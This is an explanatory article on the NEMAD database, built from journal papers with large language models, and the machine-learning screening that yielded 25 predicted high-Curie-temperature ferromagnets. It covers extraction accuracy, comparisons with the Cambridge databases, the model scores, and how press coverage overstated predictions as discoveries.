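# The 25 high-temperature magnetic compounds predicted from the NEMAD database

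## What was announced and what the number 25 refers to

The Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD) is a collection of magnetic measurements that Suman Itani, Yibo Zhang and Jiadong Zang of the University of New Hampshire compiled from scientific papers with the help of large language models. They trained prediction models on the collection and applied them to a separate, public database of crystals. They identified 25 compounds with predicted Curie temperatures above 500 K (227 °C) and 13 more with predicted Néel temperatures above 100 K (−173 °C).

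The 25 compounds are candidate ferromagnets. In a ferromagnet, such as iron, the atoms act as tiny magnets that line up in the same direction. Heat breaks up that alignment above the Curie temperature. Another 13 compounds are candidate antiferromagnets, in which neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions and cancel out. They lose this order above the Néel temperature.

The 25 compounds are predictions, and the university's announcement mentions no attempt to make or test any of them. News sites presented them as newly discovered magnets in February 2026.

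### From preprint to headline

*Northeast Materials Database (NEMAD)* (Itani, Zhang and Zang, 2024) first appeared as a preprint on 24 September 2024. The database then had 26,706 entries, and the paper listed 62 ferromagnetic and 19 antiferromagnetic candidates above the same two thresholds. The revision of 24 September 2025 raised the number of entries to 67,573 but cut the candidates to 25 ferromagnetic and 13 antiferromagnetic. The number 25 therefore depends on the particular round of screening.

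*Nature Communications* published the paper on 24 October 2025 as "The northeast materials database for magnetic materials". The journal version dropped the 2024 preprint's subtitle, which was about enabling the discovery of high-temperature magnetic compounds.

The publicity made the compounds prominent again. The university's release of 3 November, *UNH Researchers Harness AI to Discover Magnetic Materials* (Potier, 2025), described a database of 67,573 entries "including 25 previously unrecognized compounds that remain magnetic even at high temperatures". Two days later, the Concord Monitor's *UNH A.I. hunts through massive database, finds new magnetic materials* (2025) used nearly the same sentence. Wide coverage came three months later. On 8 February 2026, SciTechDaily published a reworked version under the same byline, *Breakthrough AI Tool Identifies 25 Previously Unknown Magnetic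 Materials* (Potier, 2026), which changed "unrecognized" to "unknown".

The abstract of the 2025 version is more carefully worded. In it, Itani and colleagues call the compounds "candidates with a predicted" Curie or Néel temperature, while the university's release uses neither "candidate" nor "predicted." The abstract gives the compounds' source as the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures with properties calculated from quantum mechanics.

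The compounds' Curie temperatures are predictions. Confirming that a compound remains magnetic at 500 K requires making a sample, heating it and measuring it. The researchers worked from a chemical formula for each compound and models fitted to the measured temperatures of other compounds. In the 2024 version, they stated that experiments had yet to verify the listed compounds and encouraged other groups to try. But on a university poster from that stage of the project, Itani, Zhang and Zang left out the word "predicted" when they reported having identified 62 ferromagnetic compounds "with Curie temperatures greater than 500K".

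The release also wrongly places the 25 compounds in NEMAD. Each NEMAD entry records a published experimental measurement. Mahata and Priefer (2026), who used the public data for their own search in *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys*, describe it as a compilation of experimentally reported materials. In the 2024 version, the researchers began their search for new compounds by removing every Materials Project compound that NEMAD already contained, so none of the candidates were in the database. A phrase like "67,573 entries, including 25 compounds" wrongly counts the predictions among the measurements used to make them. The SciTechDaily text also reverses the order of the work. It says the models first identify which materials are magnetic, and "these results" then fill the database.

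"Unrecognized" is defensible if it means that nobody had singled these compounds out as high-temperature magnets, though whether that is true of each one depends on the older experimental literature. "Unknown" is harder to defend, since the Materials Project had already listed all of them. "Remain magnetic" is a stronger claim than the evidence in the abstract supports.

The figure of 67,573 counts entries in NEMAD, and several entries can describe the same compound, so the database contains fewer distinct magnetic materials than that. Mahata and Priefer used a small part of the database, 1,736 records before cleaning, and found 164 compositions with more than one record each.

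Some coverage kept these distinctions. *Artificial intelligence scanned thousands of articles and created a huge database*, an undated article on the Israeli science news site Hayadan, says the researchers looked for candidates by running their models on external databases. It also cautions that NEMAD "does not replace experimentation".

### Magnetic order and heat

Electrons behave like tiny magnets because of a quantum property called spin. In most solids, they pair off with opposite spins and their magnetism cancels. Atoms of iron, cobalt, manganese and some other elements can keep unpaired electrons, which give the atom a magnetic moment, like a compass needle with a fixed strength and a changeable direction.

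A material shows no overall magnetism if its atoms' magnetic moments point in random directions. The exchange interaction lines them up. It arises from the electrical repulsion between electrons together with the quantum rule that keeps electrons of the same spin apart, and it is far stronger than the ordinary magnetic pull between two atoms. The University of Minnesota's *Classes of Magnetic Materials* compares it to a magnetic field of about 1,000 tesla, while a hospital MRI scanner typically works at 1.5 or 3 tesla.

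Exchange can favour parallel neighbouring moments, which gives a ferromagnet, or opposite ones, which gives an antiferromagnet, depending on the elements and the distances between their atoms. In a ferrimagnet, neighbouring moments point in opposite directions but have unequal strengths, so some magnetism remains. Magnetite, the oldest known magnetic material, is a ferrimagnet. Ferrimagnets also have Curie temperatures, and the 2024 version of NEMAD sorted its records by the kind of temperature each paper reported, so "ferromagnetic" in this work probably includes some ferrimagnets.

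Heat disrupts the magnetic order that exchange creates. The hotter the crystal, the further its magnetic moments fluctuate from their preferred direction. The order vanishes at a definite temperature rather than fading away gradually over a wide range, and a simplified textbook model called mean-field theory explains why.

Suppose that each moment can point only up or down and has z neighbours, and that each pair of neighbours has energy −J when parallel and +J when opposed. Write m for the average alignment, from 0 (random) to 1 (perfect). If we replace the neighbours of a moment by their average, the strength of the pull on it is zJm, and the standard statistics of heat then give

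m = tanh(zJm / kT)

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The alignment appears on both sides of the equation because it sustains itself: moments stay aligned only so far as their neighbours do. The random state, m = 0, always solves the equation. A solution with m above zero exists only when zJ is larger than kT. The order therefore disappears at the temperature where kT equals zJ, and in this model that is the Curie temperature. Stronger exchange, or more neighbours, means a higher one.

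As the temperature rises, the alignment falls slowly at first, then steeply near the Curie temperature. In the model, it is still 0.96 at half the Curie temperature but only 0.53 at nine tenths. Real magnets follow somewhat different curves, but their alignment also falls steeply near the end, so a magnet has to work well below its Curie temperature to be of much use. Above that temperature, the atoms keep their moments, but the moments no longer share a common direction. An antiferromagnet loses its order in the same way at its Néel temperature, but a nearby compass would not detect the change because the moments already cancelled each other.

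The term "high temperature" fits the 25 ferromagnets in the announcement but does not necessarily fit the 13 antiferromagnets, because the two groups have different thresholds. A ferromagnet that stays ordered to 500 K has some 200 degrees to spare above room temperature. An antiferromagnet with a Néel temperature just over 100 K loses its order at a temperature far colder than any Antarctic winter.

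Many known materials have Curie temperatures above 500 K, the threshold used for the shortlist. Iron's is 1,043 K. In the 2024 version of the paper, Itani and colleagues counted 11,923 distinct ferromagnetic compositions in their training data. About 22% of these, or roughly 2,600, have Curie temperatures above 600 K.

Few strong permanent magnets are made without rare-earth elements, a family of metals that includes neodymium and dysprosium. Ames Lab's *Researchers use AI to find new magnetic materials without critical elements* lists both metals among the materials that high-performance magnets depend on and that are in high demand but limited supply. Rare earths mainly contribute magnetic anisotropy, the energy cost of turning the magnetization away from a particular direction in the crystal, rather than a high Curie temperature. In a neodymium magnet, the iron supplies most of the magnetization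 and resistance to heat, while the neodymium atoms' lopsided electron clouds hold the magnetization in one direction. Without anisotropy, the opposing fields in a motor would soon demagnetize the magnet. In the university's release, Itani says sustainable magnetic materials will hopefully reduce dependence on rare earths. A high Curie temperature is necessary for that but far from sufficient.

### Why Curie temperatures are hard to calculate

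Exchange sets the Curie temperature and follows from quantum mechanics, so in principle the Curie temperature can be computed without training a model on old papers. The standard tool for such computations is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method that calculates a solid's properties from the density of its electrons. DFT is good at finding a crystal's lowest-energy state, and it often gives the size of the magnetic moments accurately. But the lowest-energy state is the state at absolute zero, so finding it isn't enough to determine the Curie temperature, which depends on how the crystal behaves when hot.

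To find the temperature at which magnetic order disappears, a physicist first uses DFT to compute the electronic structure and extracts from it the strength of the exchange between each pair of atoms. The physicist puts those strengths into a simpler model made up only of interacting magnetic moments, then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which turns the moments at random with probabilities set by the temperature, to see at what temperature they lose their order.

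Tran and Li (2025), in *Realistic finite temperature simulations for the magnetic and transport properties of ferromagnets*, show that the calculated Curie temperature of iron depends heavily on the method. A simple estimate, using mean-field theory and the energy difference between aligned and randomly oriented moments, gave 1,867.5 K, almost 80% too high. A Monte Carlo simulation with 128,000 atoms gave 1,503 K. When they also accounted for atomic vibrations, which weaken the exchange between neighbouring atoms, they got 1,060.9 K, close to the measured 1,043 K. They cite an earlier calculation that used a different version of DFT and gave about 800 K.

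Curie temperatures are hard to calculate partly because the energies involved are small. At 500 K, kT is about 0.043 electronvolts, around a hundredth of the energy of a typical chemical bond. An error that would hardly matter in a calculation of bonding can change a calculated Curie temperature by hundreds of degrees.

Iron is also one of the simplest magnetic crystals, with one element and a small repeating unit. For more complicated compounds, *Predicting the Curie temperature of magnetic materials* (2024) describes extracting exchange strengths as cumbersome and dependent on manual choices, such as how many shells of neighbours to include. Most studies have therefore treated only one compound or a handful. Screening a large database this way would require automating much of that judgement first.

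The Materials Project does not fill the gap, because its database covers only the size and arrangement of atomic moments at absolute zero, according to its documentation, *Magnetic Properties*. By default, the calculations start every material as a ferromagnet, since trying all the possible arrangements would take too much computing time. A material often stays in that state even when its true lowest-energy arrangement is different. The documentation therefore describes most of the magnetic labels as results of the calculation rather than predictions of the real ground state. The exceptions are several thousand magnetic oxides for which the project has systematically compared different arrangements.

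The Materials Project could supply the New Hampshire team with formulas, crystal structures and a provisional label of "ferromagnetic" or "antiferromagnetic", but no Curie temperatures. Itani and colleagues set out to collect the thousands of Curie temperatures that experimenters had measured over the decades, which were scattered through the text and tables of journal articles.

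## How the database was built from published papers

In the university's release, Potier quotes Itani as saying that collecting the measurements by hand "would take an enormous amount of effort". The three researchers instead had large language models read the papers, using software that they and four colleagues had developed a few months earlier.

In the 2024 version, Itani and colleagues explain that they searched journal websites for the words "ferromagnetic", "anti-ferromagnetic", "Curie" and "Néel". This gave them about 40,000 DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers assign to articles. (On their poster, they put the number at more than 50,000, for the same 26,706 entries.) They downloaded the articles from the scientific publisher Elsevier, mostly as XML, a format in which labels mark off the title, sections and table cells. A script converted the text and tables to plain text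 and saved each article's DOI, title, abstract and body under separate headings.

At least 33% of the 40,000 articles contributed nothing to the database, since it has only 26,706 entries and each contributing article supplied at least one. Many papers mention a Curie temperature without reporting a measurement of it.

### From five excerpts to the whole paper

In *GPTArticleExtractor*, Zhang, Itani and colleagues (2024) describe the first version of the software, which they ran on 22,120 articles from the *Journal of Magnetism and Magnetic Materials*. It used two OpenAI models, the cheap GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. GPT-3.5 first checked each title and abstract to determine whether the article was a research study about materials. If it was, the software split the article into chunks of 500 tokens. A token is a word or part of one, so each chunk is roughly 375 words of ordinary English.

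The software then picked out the chunks most likely to answer a given question, such as what Curie or Néel temperature the article reported. It converted the question and every chunk into vectors, long lists of numbers calculated so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The distance between a question q and a chunk c is

d(q, c) = √[(q₁ − c₁)² + (q₂ − c₂)² + …]

and the five chunks at the smallest distance went to GPT-3.5 along with the question. The software repeated this for four questions, on the temperatures, the compounds, the crystal structure and the crystal's symmetry. GPT-4 combined the four answers with the title and abstract into one structured record.

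The excerpts kept the cost down. GPT-4 cost $0.06 per 1,000 tokens, thirty times as much as GPT-3.5. If the articles averaged 10,000 tokens, processing all 22,120 in full with GPT-4 would have cost about $13,000. The models of the time also accepted only a limited amount of text at once.

The software flagged 4,639 articles as reporting magnetic materials, and the team compared every resulting record with its article. Of the records, 44.5% had both a transition temperature and structural information, 35.9% had only one of these, 2.8% came from purely theoretical papers, and 16.8% were irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues give the accuracy as 83.2%, but that figure counts all except the irrelevant records as successes, including those from theoretical papers, which they discarded. The final database had 2,035 entries.

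The researchers also read 100 articles that the software had passed over and found that 13 of them belonged in the database. From this they estimated that the software had missed about 2,000 eligible articles, roughly as many as it had found. Some sentences that gave temperatures were long and complicated, and the 500-token limit could cut them in half. Other temperatures appeared only in tables or images, which the software couldn't read.

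For NEMAD, Itani and colleagues wrote new questions covering more properties and at first kept the same method. They found that it worked poorly on articles that reported several materials. The software sometimes missed materials and properties, and it handled proportions written as variables poorly. Papers on magnetism often study a series such as La₁₋ₓSrₓMnO₃, in which strontium replaces more of the lanthanum as x increases. The general formula may appear in the methods section, the values of x in a table and the temperatures several pages later. Five excerpts can easily leave out one of these, which leaves the record incomplete or missing.

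They solved much of this with GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model that could take in far more text. They gave it the whole article except the introduction and the reference list. The team doesn't explain the omission, but introductions mostly summarize other people's measurements, which could otherwise enter the database under the wrong paper. GPT-4o returned a list with a separate record for each composition. The new script also included the contents of tables, though the model presumably still couldn't extract values shown only in a graph. Itani and colleagues describe the results as more comprehensive and precise than before, but give no figures for the improvement.

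### What an entry contains

Each entry in the 2024 version has fifteen fields. The table below shows them filled in from the following sentence, whose wording and measurements are invented: "Samples of Mn₅₋ₓFeₓGe₃ annealed at 850 °C are hexagonal (space group P6₃/mcm), with Curie temperatures of 310 K for x = 0.5 and 335 K for x = 1; the latter has a coercivity of 40 Oe at 5 K."

| Field | Unit | Entry for x = 0.5 | Entry for x = 1 |
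|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical composition | | Mn₄.₅Fe₀.₅Ge₃ | Mn₄FeGe₃ |
| Curie temperature | K | 310 | 335 |
| Néel temperature | K | | |
| Curie–Weiss temperature | K | | |
| Crystal structure | | hexagonal | hexagonal |
| Lattice structure | | | |
| Lattice parameter | | | |
| Space group | | P6₃/mcm | P6₃/mcm |
| Coercivity | Oe | | 40 |
| Magnetization | A/m | | |
| Magnetic moment | μB | | |
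| Remanence | A/m | | |
| Susceptibility | | | |
| DOI | | that of the article | that of the article |
| Experimental | yes/no | yes | yes |

The space group is the crystal's symmetry type, one of 230 possible. Coercivity is the opposing magnetic field needed to demagnetize a magnet, given here in oersteds. Remanence is the magnetization left after an applied field is removed. Susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a field. The Curie–Weiss temperature is extrapolated from the susceptibility well above the transition. If it differs greatly from the temperature at which the material orders, interactions between the atoms are probably competing.

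To fill in the first field, the model has to substitute each value of x into the formula. The prompt contains an explicit instruction to give an exact composition and any values given for the variables. The sentence also gives the annealing temperature (850 °C) and the temperature at which the coercivity was 40 Oe (5 K), but neither has a field, so a user has to follow the DOI to the paper to find them.

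The database has no field for whether a material is a ferromagnet or an antiferromagnet. The team inferred this from the Curie and Néel temperatures, and classed about 65% of the entries as ferromagnets and 33% as antiferromagnets. About 3% have both temperatures. Itani and colleagues think the share of antiferromagnets may be small partly because the team relied on Elsevier papers. Many antiferromagnets are oxides, and physicists often publish work on oxides elsewhere, such as in American Physical Society journals.

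The 2024 version of NEMAD covers 84 elements, and about 40% of its 26,706 entries are compounds of exactly three elements. To prepare training data for a classifier, the team reduced the entries to about 16,800 distinct compositions.

A full description of magnetic order includes the direction of each atom's magnetic moment and how the pattern repeats through the crystal. Physicists measure this mainly by scattering neutrons off the material. MAGNDATA, a hand-compiled collection, has such descriptions, but it held only 2,447 entries in October 2026, according to *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026). NEMAD has nearly 28 times as many entries, but it lists at most the kind of magnetic order for each.

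### From 26,706 to 67,573 entries

For the 2024 version, Itani and colleagues kept a composition only if GPT-4o had found a transition temperature for it. But according to Mahata and Priefer, the published database accepts a composition with a transition temperature or any other magnetic property, such as coercivity. They also list "historical sources" as well as scientific articles as sources of its data.

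The looser rule and additional papers could both have contributed to the growth. The looser rule alone would have enlarged the database, because compositions the team had previously discarded would now qualify. So although the number of entries grew 2.5-fold, the number of Curie temperatures may have grown much less. Entries with only a coercivity can't be used to train a model to predict Curie temperatures.

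Burganova, Piyanzina and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect prediction and screening of frustrated magnetic materials using machine learning*, describe NEMAD as having more than 33,000 records and 19 features. That is about half the published number of entries and four more fields than the 2024 version had. They may have used an intermediate release or only part of the database.

### How accurate the entries are

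Itani and colleagues checked 200 randomly chosen records from the 2024 version against the original articles and reported an overall precision of 0.97. Precision is the share of extracted records that are correct:

precision = correct records / (correct records + wrong records)

If they counted whole records this way, about six of the 200 were wrong. With a sample of that size, the precision of the whole database probably lies between 94% and 99%. At 97%, about 800 of the 26,706 entries would contain an error. The result may not hold for the roughly 41,000 entries added later, some under a different rule.

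Because the check started from records in the database, it couldn't reveal what was missing. The measure for that is recall, the share of the available facts that the software found:

recall = correct records / (correct records + missed records)

If a paper reports ten compounds and the database has a correct record of only one, the precision is 100% but the recall is 10%. The team gives no recall for NEMAD in the main text of the 2024 version. The nearest evidence is the check of 100 articles that the earlier software passed over, and GPT-4o has probably improved on that software.

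The missing records are probably not a random sample of the literature, which makes their absence more harmful. Values are more likely to be missing if they appear only in graphs or come from older papers. When Zhang and colleagues reviewed the earlier software's output by hand, they discarded a disproportionate share of the records from articles published before about 2012. They left out all articles from before 2000 because many exist only as PDF files. That is a serious gap for a search for high-temperature magnets, since researchers measured many of the classic magnetic alloys decades before 2000. The "historical sources" in the published database may have filled part of this gap.

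A check against the articles also can't catch mistakes in the articles themselves. If an impure sample gave a Curie temperature 50 degrees too high, and GPT-4o copied the number, the record counts as correct.

### The Cambridge databases

Before NEMAD, Court and Cole built a similar database at the University of Cambridge, described in *Auto-generated materials database of Curie and Néel temperatures via semi-supervised relationship extraction* (2018). They extracted 39,822 records from 68,078 articles without a large language model. Instead, they used ChemDataExtractor, a program that recognizes chemical names and compares sentences with hand-written rules. A rule might look for a compound, the words "Curie temperature", a number and a unit, in a particular order.

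Such rules fail when an author phrases the sentence slightly differently. Court and Cole therefore added an algorithm called Snowball, which learns phrasings from examples. They supplied 870 facts collected by hand, such as bismuth ferrite's Néel temperature of 640 K. Snowball searched a set of articles for sentences stating those facts, grouped similar sentences and derived a template from each group. It could then recognize new facts in sentences close enough to a template. But it produced only 1,350 of the records, and the hand-written rules produced the rest.

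In a sample of 200 records, 73% were correct. Court and Cole estimated recall by comparing the software's output with data they had extracted by hand from 50 articles. The software had captured 56% of those data. They favoured precision over recall because they considered wrong records more damaging than missing ones.

Kelly and Cole (2025), in *A dataset of Curie and Néel temperatures auto-generated with ChemDataExtractor*, repeated the extraction with newer versions of both programs. Their version of Snowball came already trained on sentences about semiconductors and took only minutes to set up. Their check covered 230 articles.

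| Database | Articles searched | Entries | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 2018 | 68,078 | 39,822 | 73% | 56% |
| Cambridge, 2025 | 108,181 | 56,037 | 72% | 61% |
| NEMAD, 2024 version | about 40,000 | 26,706 | 97% | none given |

By these figures, more than a quarter of the Cambridge records are wrong, compared with about 3% in NEMAD. The teams ran different tests on different samples, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is too large to be explained by sampling error. A language model that reads a whole article can connect a temperature in one section with a formula in another. Snowball works within single sentences, and ChemDataExtractor's step for linking facts across paragraphs often fails on complicated text.

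The two Cambridge databases also show how much such software can miss. The first contains 17,097 distinct compounds and the second 18,819, but Kelly and Cole found only 3,740 in both. The choice of publishers and variant names for the same compound must explain some of the difference, but we would also expect a modest overlap when each search misses around 40% of what is in its articles.

Many of the Cambridge errors come from terms with more than one meaning. Physicists write T_c both for the Curie temperature and for the temperature below which a material becomes a superconductor, and Court and Cole acknowledge that their software confused the two. Kelly and Cole's software sometimes mistook the Curie–Weiss temperature, also called the "paramagnetic Curie temperature", for the ordinary Curie temperature. Some of those values were below absolute zero, which is possible for a Curie–Weiss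 temperature because it is extrapolated, but not for a real transition. Kelly and Cole deleted these, but positive Curie–Weiss temperatures would have passed the filter.

"Curie temperature" can mean the temperature at which a material loses its ferromagnetism or the temperature at which it loses its electric polarization. To demonstrate the quality of their data, Court and Cole averaged their records for bismuth ferrite, the most common inorganic compound in the database, and got a Curie temperature of 1,097 K. This agrees with the accepted value for the loss of electric polarization, but bismuth ferrite is an antiferromagnet that loses its magnetic order near 640 K. A model given the whole paper has the context to distinguish the two meanings, but a single mistake could still record an antiferromagnet as a high-temperature ferromagnet.

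Every record in the 2025 Cambridge database includes the sentence it came from, so a reader can quickly spot this kind of mistake. The 2024 version of NEMAD identifies each record's source only by the article's DOI.

NEMAD's precision is higher than the F1 scores of another project that used language models, but the two measures aren't directly comparable. *Automated Extraction of Multicomponent Alloy Data Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that processed more than 10,000 articles on alloys, with F1 scores of about 0.83 for text and 0.88 for tables. F1 combines precision P and recall R in a single number, 2PR / (P + R), so a system with a precision of 0.97 would score 0.83 if its recall were 0.73.

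### What later users had to clean

Burganova and colleagues used NEMAD to look for frustrated magnets, in which competing interactions hinder magnetic order. They needed Néel and Curie–Weiss temperatures for this, and they report that the data first required "extensive curation". Many composition fields contained both formulas and comments about how the sample was made, its particle size, its shape or its isotopes. The team deleted the comments and ran the formulas through a program that checks and standardizes them. They also averaged duplicate measurements and discarded compositions with conflicting values.

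Itani and colleagues counted 5,389 distinct antiferromagnetic compounds in the smaller 2024 version of NEMAD. A later team started with more than 33,000 records and kept 3,942 compounds for predicting Néel temperatures and 2,378 for predicting Curie–Weiss temperatures. The two teams may have used different releases, but stricter cleaning probably explains part of the drop from 5,389 to 3,942.

The comments probably ended up among the formulas because the database had no other place for them. Deleting them lets a computer read the formulas but also removes the only sign that one record describes a fine powder and another a solid piece of the same compound. Averaging the two records then gives a value that may not fit either sample.

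NEMAD's structural fields give a crystal's symmetry, as a space group, but not the positions of its atoms, which some of the more powerful prediction models need. In *A New Workflow for Materials Discovery*, Schoener, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to supply the positions by matching NEMAD to the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a collection of measured structures. Matching by composition alone gave 8,213 entries with Curie temperatures and 11,292 with Néel temperatures. Requiring the space group to match as well left 3,821 and 5,147, fewer than half of each.

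Several measured structures could match one NEMAD entry. When one structure matched several entries with different properties, Schoener and colleagues picked one of those entries at random.

Mahata and Priefer were searching for soft magnets, which are easy to magnetize and demagnetize, so they needed records with both a Curie temperature and a coercivity. The file they worked from had no information on heat treatment, microstructure (the size and arrangement of the crystal grains) or measurement temperature. NEMAD itself has a DOI field, but their file had no source identifiers, so they couldn't tell whether two records came from the same experiment.

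Mahata and Priefer had more than one measurement for some compositions, so they could see how far the values disagreed. The median gap between the highest and lowest Curie temperature for the same composition was 42 K. For coercivity, the highest value was typically about four times the lowest. Coercivity depends heavily on grain size and defects, so two samples with the same formula can differ that much without any mistake in the data. The Curie temperature depends much less on how a sample was made, but it can still shift with the arrangement of the atoms or with small departures from the stated formula. Mahata and Priefer also list misread text and transcription errors as possible causes, but they couldn't separate these from real differences without the history of each sample.

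## How a chemical formula becomes a predicted Curie temperature

The models that Itani and colleagues trained on NEMAD work in two stages. A classifier first labels a chemical formula as ferromagnetic, antiferromagnetic or non-magnetic. Regression models then estimate the Curie temperature of a ferromagnet or the Néel temperature of an antiferromagnet. In the 2024 version, the main models use only the compound's formula as input.

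### Turning a formula into numbers

The algorithms need every compound as a list of numbers of the same length. The team gave each compound 84 fractions, one for each element in NEMAD. If nᵢ of the N atoms in a formula belong to element i, the fraction is

pᵢ = nᵢ / N

FeCo₂Ge, on the 2024 list of candidates, has four atoms in its formula, so its atomic fractions are 0.25 for iron, 0.5 for cobalt, 0.25 for germanium and 0 for the other 81 elements.

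The 2024 version describes ten more numbers, all calculated from these fractions. Six are averages over the atoms: atomic number, atomic weight, electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons), magnetic moment, and the element's column and row in the periodic table. Two more, the L2 norm and the entropy, measure how evenly the atoms are divided among the elements. The last two are the total shares of strongly magnetic elements, such as iron, cobalt and nickel, and of rare earths.

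| Input | Formula | Value for FeCo₂Ge |
|---|---|---|
| Average atomic number | Σ pᵢZᵢ | 0.25 × 26 + 0.5 × 27 + 0.25 × 32 = 28.0 |
| L2 norm | √(Σ pᵢ²) | √(0.0625 + 0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.612 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | 0.347 + 0.347 + 0.347 = 1.04 |
| Share of Fe, Co and Ni | sum of their pᵢ | 0.75 |
| Share of rare earths | sum of their pᵢ | 0 |

A pure element has an L2 norm of 1 and an entropy of 0. Three elements in equal parts have an L2 norm of 0.577 and an entropy of 1.10, so FeCo₂Ge is close to an even mixture.

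The 84 fractions are necessary because different materials can have the same averages. For example, FeCo₂Ge has an average atomic number of 28, an average column of 10 and an average row of 4, the same values as nickel, which it doesn't contain.

The ten extra numbers can be calculated from the fractions and a table of the elements, so they add no new measurement of the compound. They can still help an algorithm by indicating, for example, that cobalt is more similar to iron than to oxygen. The help seems to be small when there are thousands of training examples. *Machine learning predictions of high-Curie-temperature materials* (Belot, Taufour and colleagues, 2023) reports an average error of 69 K from element fractions alone and 70 K from twenty descriptors selected from a set of 428, most of them based on atomic properties.

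### The three kinds of model

A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. To grow a tree, the algorithm draws a random sample of the training compounds and finds the question that best separates them, such as whether the iron fraction is above 0.1. It then splits each of the two resulting groups the same way, until no further split helps. At each split it considers only nine or ten randomly chosen features, which keeps the trees different from one another.

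In each tree, a new compound follows the questions down to one of the final groups. The classifier has 500 trees. Each assigns the compound the label of its final group, and the classifier outputs the most common label. The temperature model has 1,000 trees. Each outputs the average temperature of the training compounds in the final group, and the model averages the 1,000 outputs.

XGBoost, short for extreme gradient boosting, also uses trees but builds them one after another. It starts with the same guess for every compound and fits a tree to the errors of that guess. It then adds a small part of the tree's output to the prediction, fits another tree to the errors that remain, and so on:

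new prediction = old prediction + 0.08 × output of the new tree

The 0.08 is the learning rate, which the team set. Suppose the first guess is 350 K and the measured value is 950 K. A tree that estimated the 600 K error perfectly would raise the prediction by only 48 K, but fifty trees that each estimated the remaining error perfectly would bring it within 10 K of the measurement. Small steps limit the error that one badly fitted tree can add. The team used 500 trees, each up to 12 questions deep, and fitted each one to a random 80% of the compounds and 60% of the features.

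The third kind of model is a neural network, which passes the numbers through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable weights and adds them up. If the sum is negative, the unit outputs zero instead. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error on the training compounds. Itani and colleagues trained 30 eight-layer networks and averaged their outputs. Networks with different starting weights make partly different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them. The 30 together did better than a single network.

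### How well the classifier sorts compounds

NEMAD contains only magnetic materials, so the team added 11,389 stable non-magnetic compounds from the Materials Project as counterexamples, bringing the total to 28,168 compositions. The team trained the random forest on 60% of these, used 20% to choose its settings and kept the last 20% for testing.

The classifier labelled 90% of the test compounds correctly. Labelling every compound "ferromagnetic" would have been right roughly 40% of the time. The classifier scored 99% on the compounds it had trained on, so only the test figure is informative.

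The classifier was weakest on antiferromagnets, recognizing 76% of them, compared with 90% of the ferromagnets and 96% of the non-magnetic compounds. When it labelled a compound antiferromagnetic, it was right 82% of the time. The training data had fewer than half as many antiferromagnets as ferromagnets. Whether neighbouring magnetic moments line up or oppose each other also depends on the distances between atoms, which a formula doesn't give.

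A classifier can have high overall accuracy but perform much worse on the rarer classes. *Learning Magnetic Order Classification from Large-Scale Materials Databases* (2025) reports accuracies of 82% and 85% for two classifiers trained on the Materials Project's magnetic labels. Their F1 scores, averaged so that every class counts equally, were 66% and 63%. The same average for the NEMAD classifier is about 88%, so its performance is more even across classes, although the two projects used different labels.

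The 96% for non-magnetic compounds may overstate how well the classifier recognizes them. Every non-magnetic example came from the Materials Project and every magnetic one from NEMAD. The Materials Project's calculated crystals have whole-number formulas, while many of NEMAD's formulas are fractional, such as Mn₄.₅Fe₀.₅Ge₃. The classifier could therefore get some answers right by recognizing which database a formula came from. This is an inference from how the team assembled the data, and they did not report such an effect. *Clever Materials* (2026) found similar shortcuts when it examined five materials prediction tasks. Predictions based on clues to a material's publication history were sometimes almost as good as the usual ones. The effect was strong in some tasks and absent in another, and standard tests did not reliably detect it.

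### The scores for Curie temperatures

Itani and colleagues scored their temperature models in three ways. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap between predicted and measured values. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large misses count for more. The third score, R², compares the errors with the spread of the measured temperatures:

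R² = 1 − RMSE² / s²

where s is the standard deviation of the measured temperatures in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always gives the average temperature scores 0.

Of the 11,923 ferromagnetic compositions in the 2024 version, 51% had Curie temperatures below 300 K. The team thought this imbalance would make the models less accurate for high Curie temperatures, so they made a second dataset by randomly deleting compositions below 300 K until they had cut the total to 8,249. This raised the share above 600 K from 22% to about 32%. They trained and tested every model on both datasets.

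| Model | Dataset | R² | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | all compounds | 0.80 | 70 K | 114 K |
| Random forest | thinned below 300 K | 0.83 | 72 K | 113 K |
| 30 neural networks | all compounds | 0.79 | 63 K | 118 K |
| 30 neural networks | thinned below 300 K | 0.84 | 64 K | 110 K |
| XGBoost | all compounds | 0.80 | 66 K | 114 K |
| XGBoost | thinned below 300 K | 0.86 | 62 K | 105 K |

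R² improved for every model on the thinned dataset, but the MAE rose slightly for the random forest and the neural networks, so Itani and colleagues' statement that all the models did better is true only of R². The team also tested each model on compounds from its own dataset, so the thinned models had a different test set.

After thinning, the random forest's R² rose from 0.80 to 0.83, although its RMSE hardly changed, from 114 K to 113 K. The rise in R² came almost entirely from the test set, because deleting cold compounds had spread the test temperatures more widely. The published scores imply a standard deviation of about 255 K in the full test set and about 274 K in the thinned one. Recalculating R² with the 113 K error and the smaller spread gives 0.80 again. XGBoost's errors did fall, but to know whether thinning improved the model, both versions would have to be tested on the same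 compounds.

In a fairer test, Belot and colleagues removed some of the compounds with low Curie temperatures from a smaller dataset and looked only at test compounds above 600 K. Removing them raised the MAE by 14 K, to 141 K. They concluded that a model apparently needs the many low-temperature compounds to predict the high-temperature ones accurately.

For the 2025 version, Itani and colleagues report an R² of 0.87 and an MAE of 56 K for Curie temperatures, and a classification accuracy of 90%, the same as before. For Néel temperatures, the R² is 0.83 and the MAE is 38 K, both worse than the 0.85 and 32 K of the best Néel model in the 2024 version. The test sets changed along with the database, so these scores aren't evidence that the Néel model got worse or that the Curie model got better.

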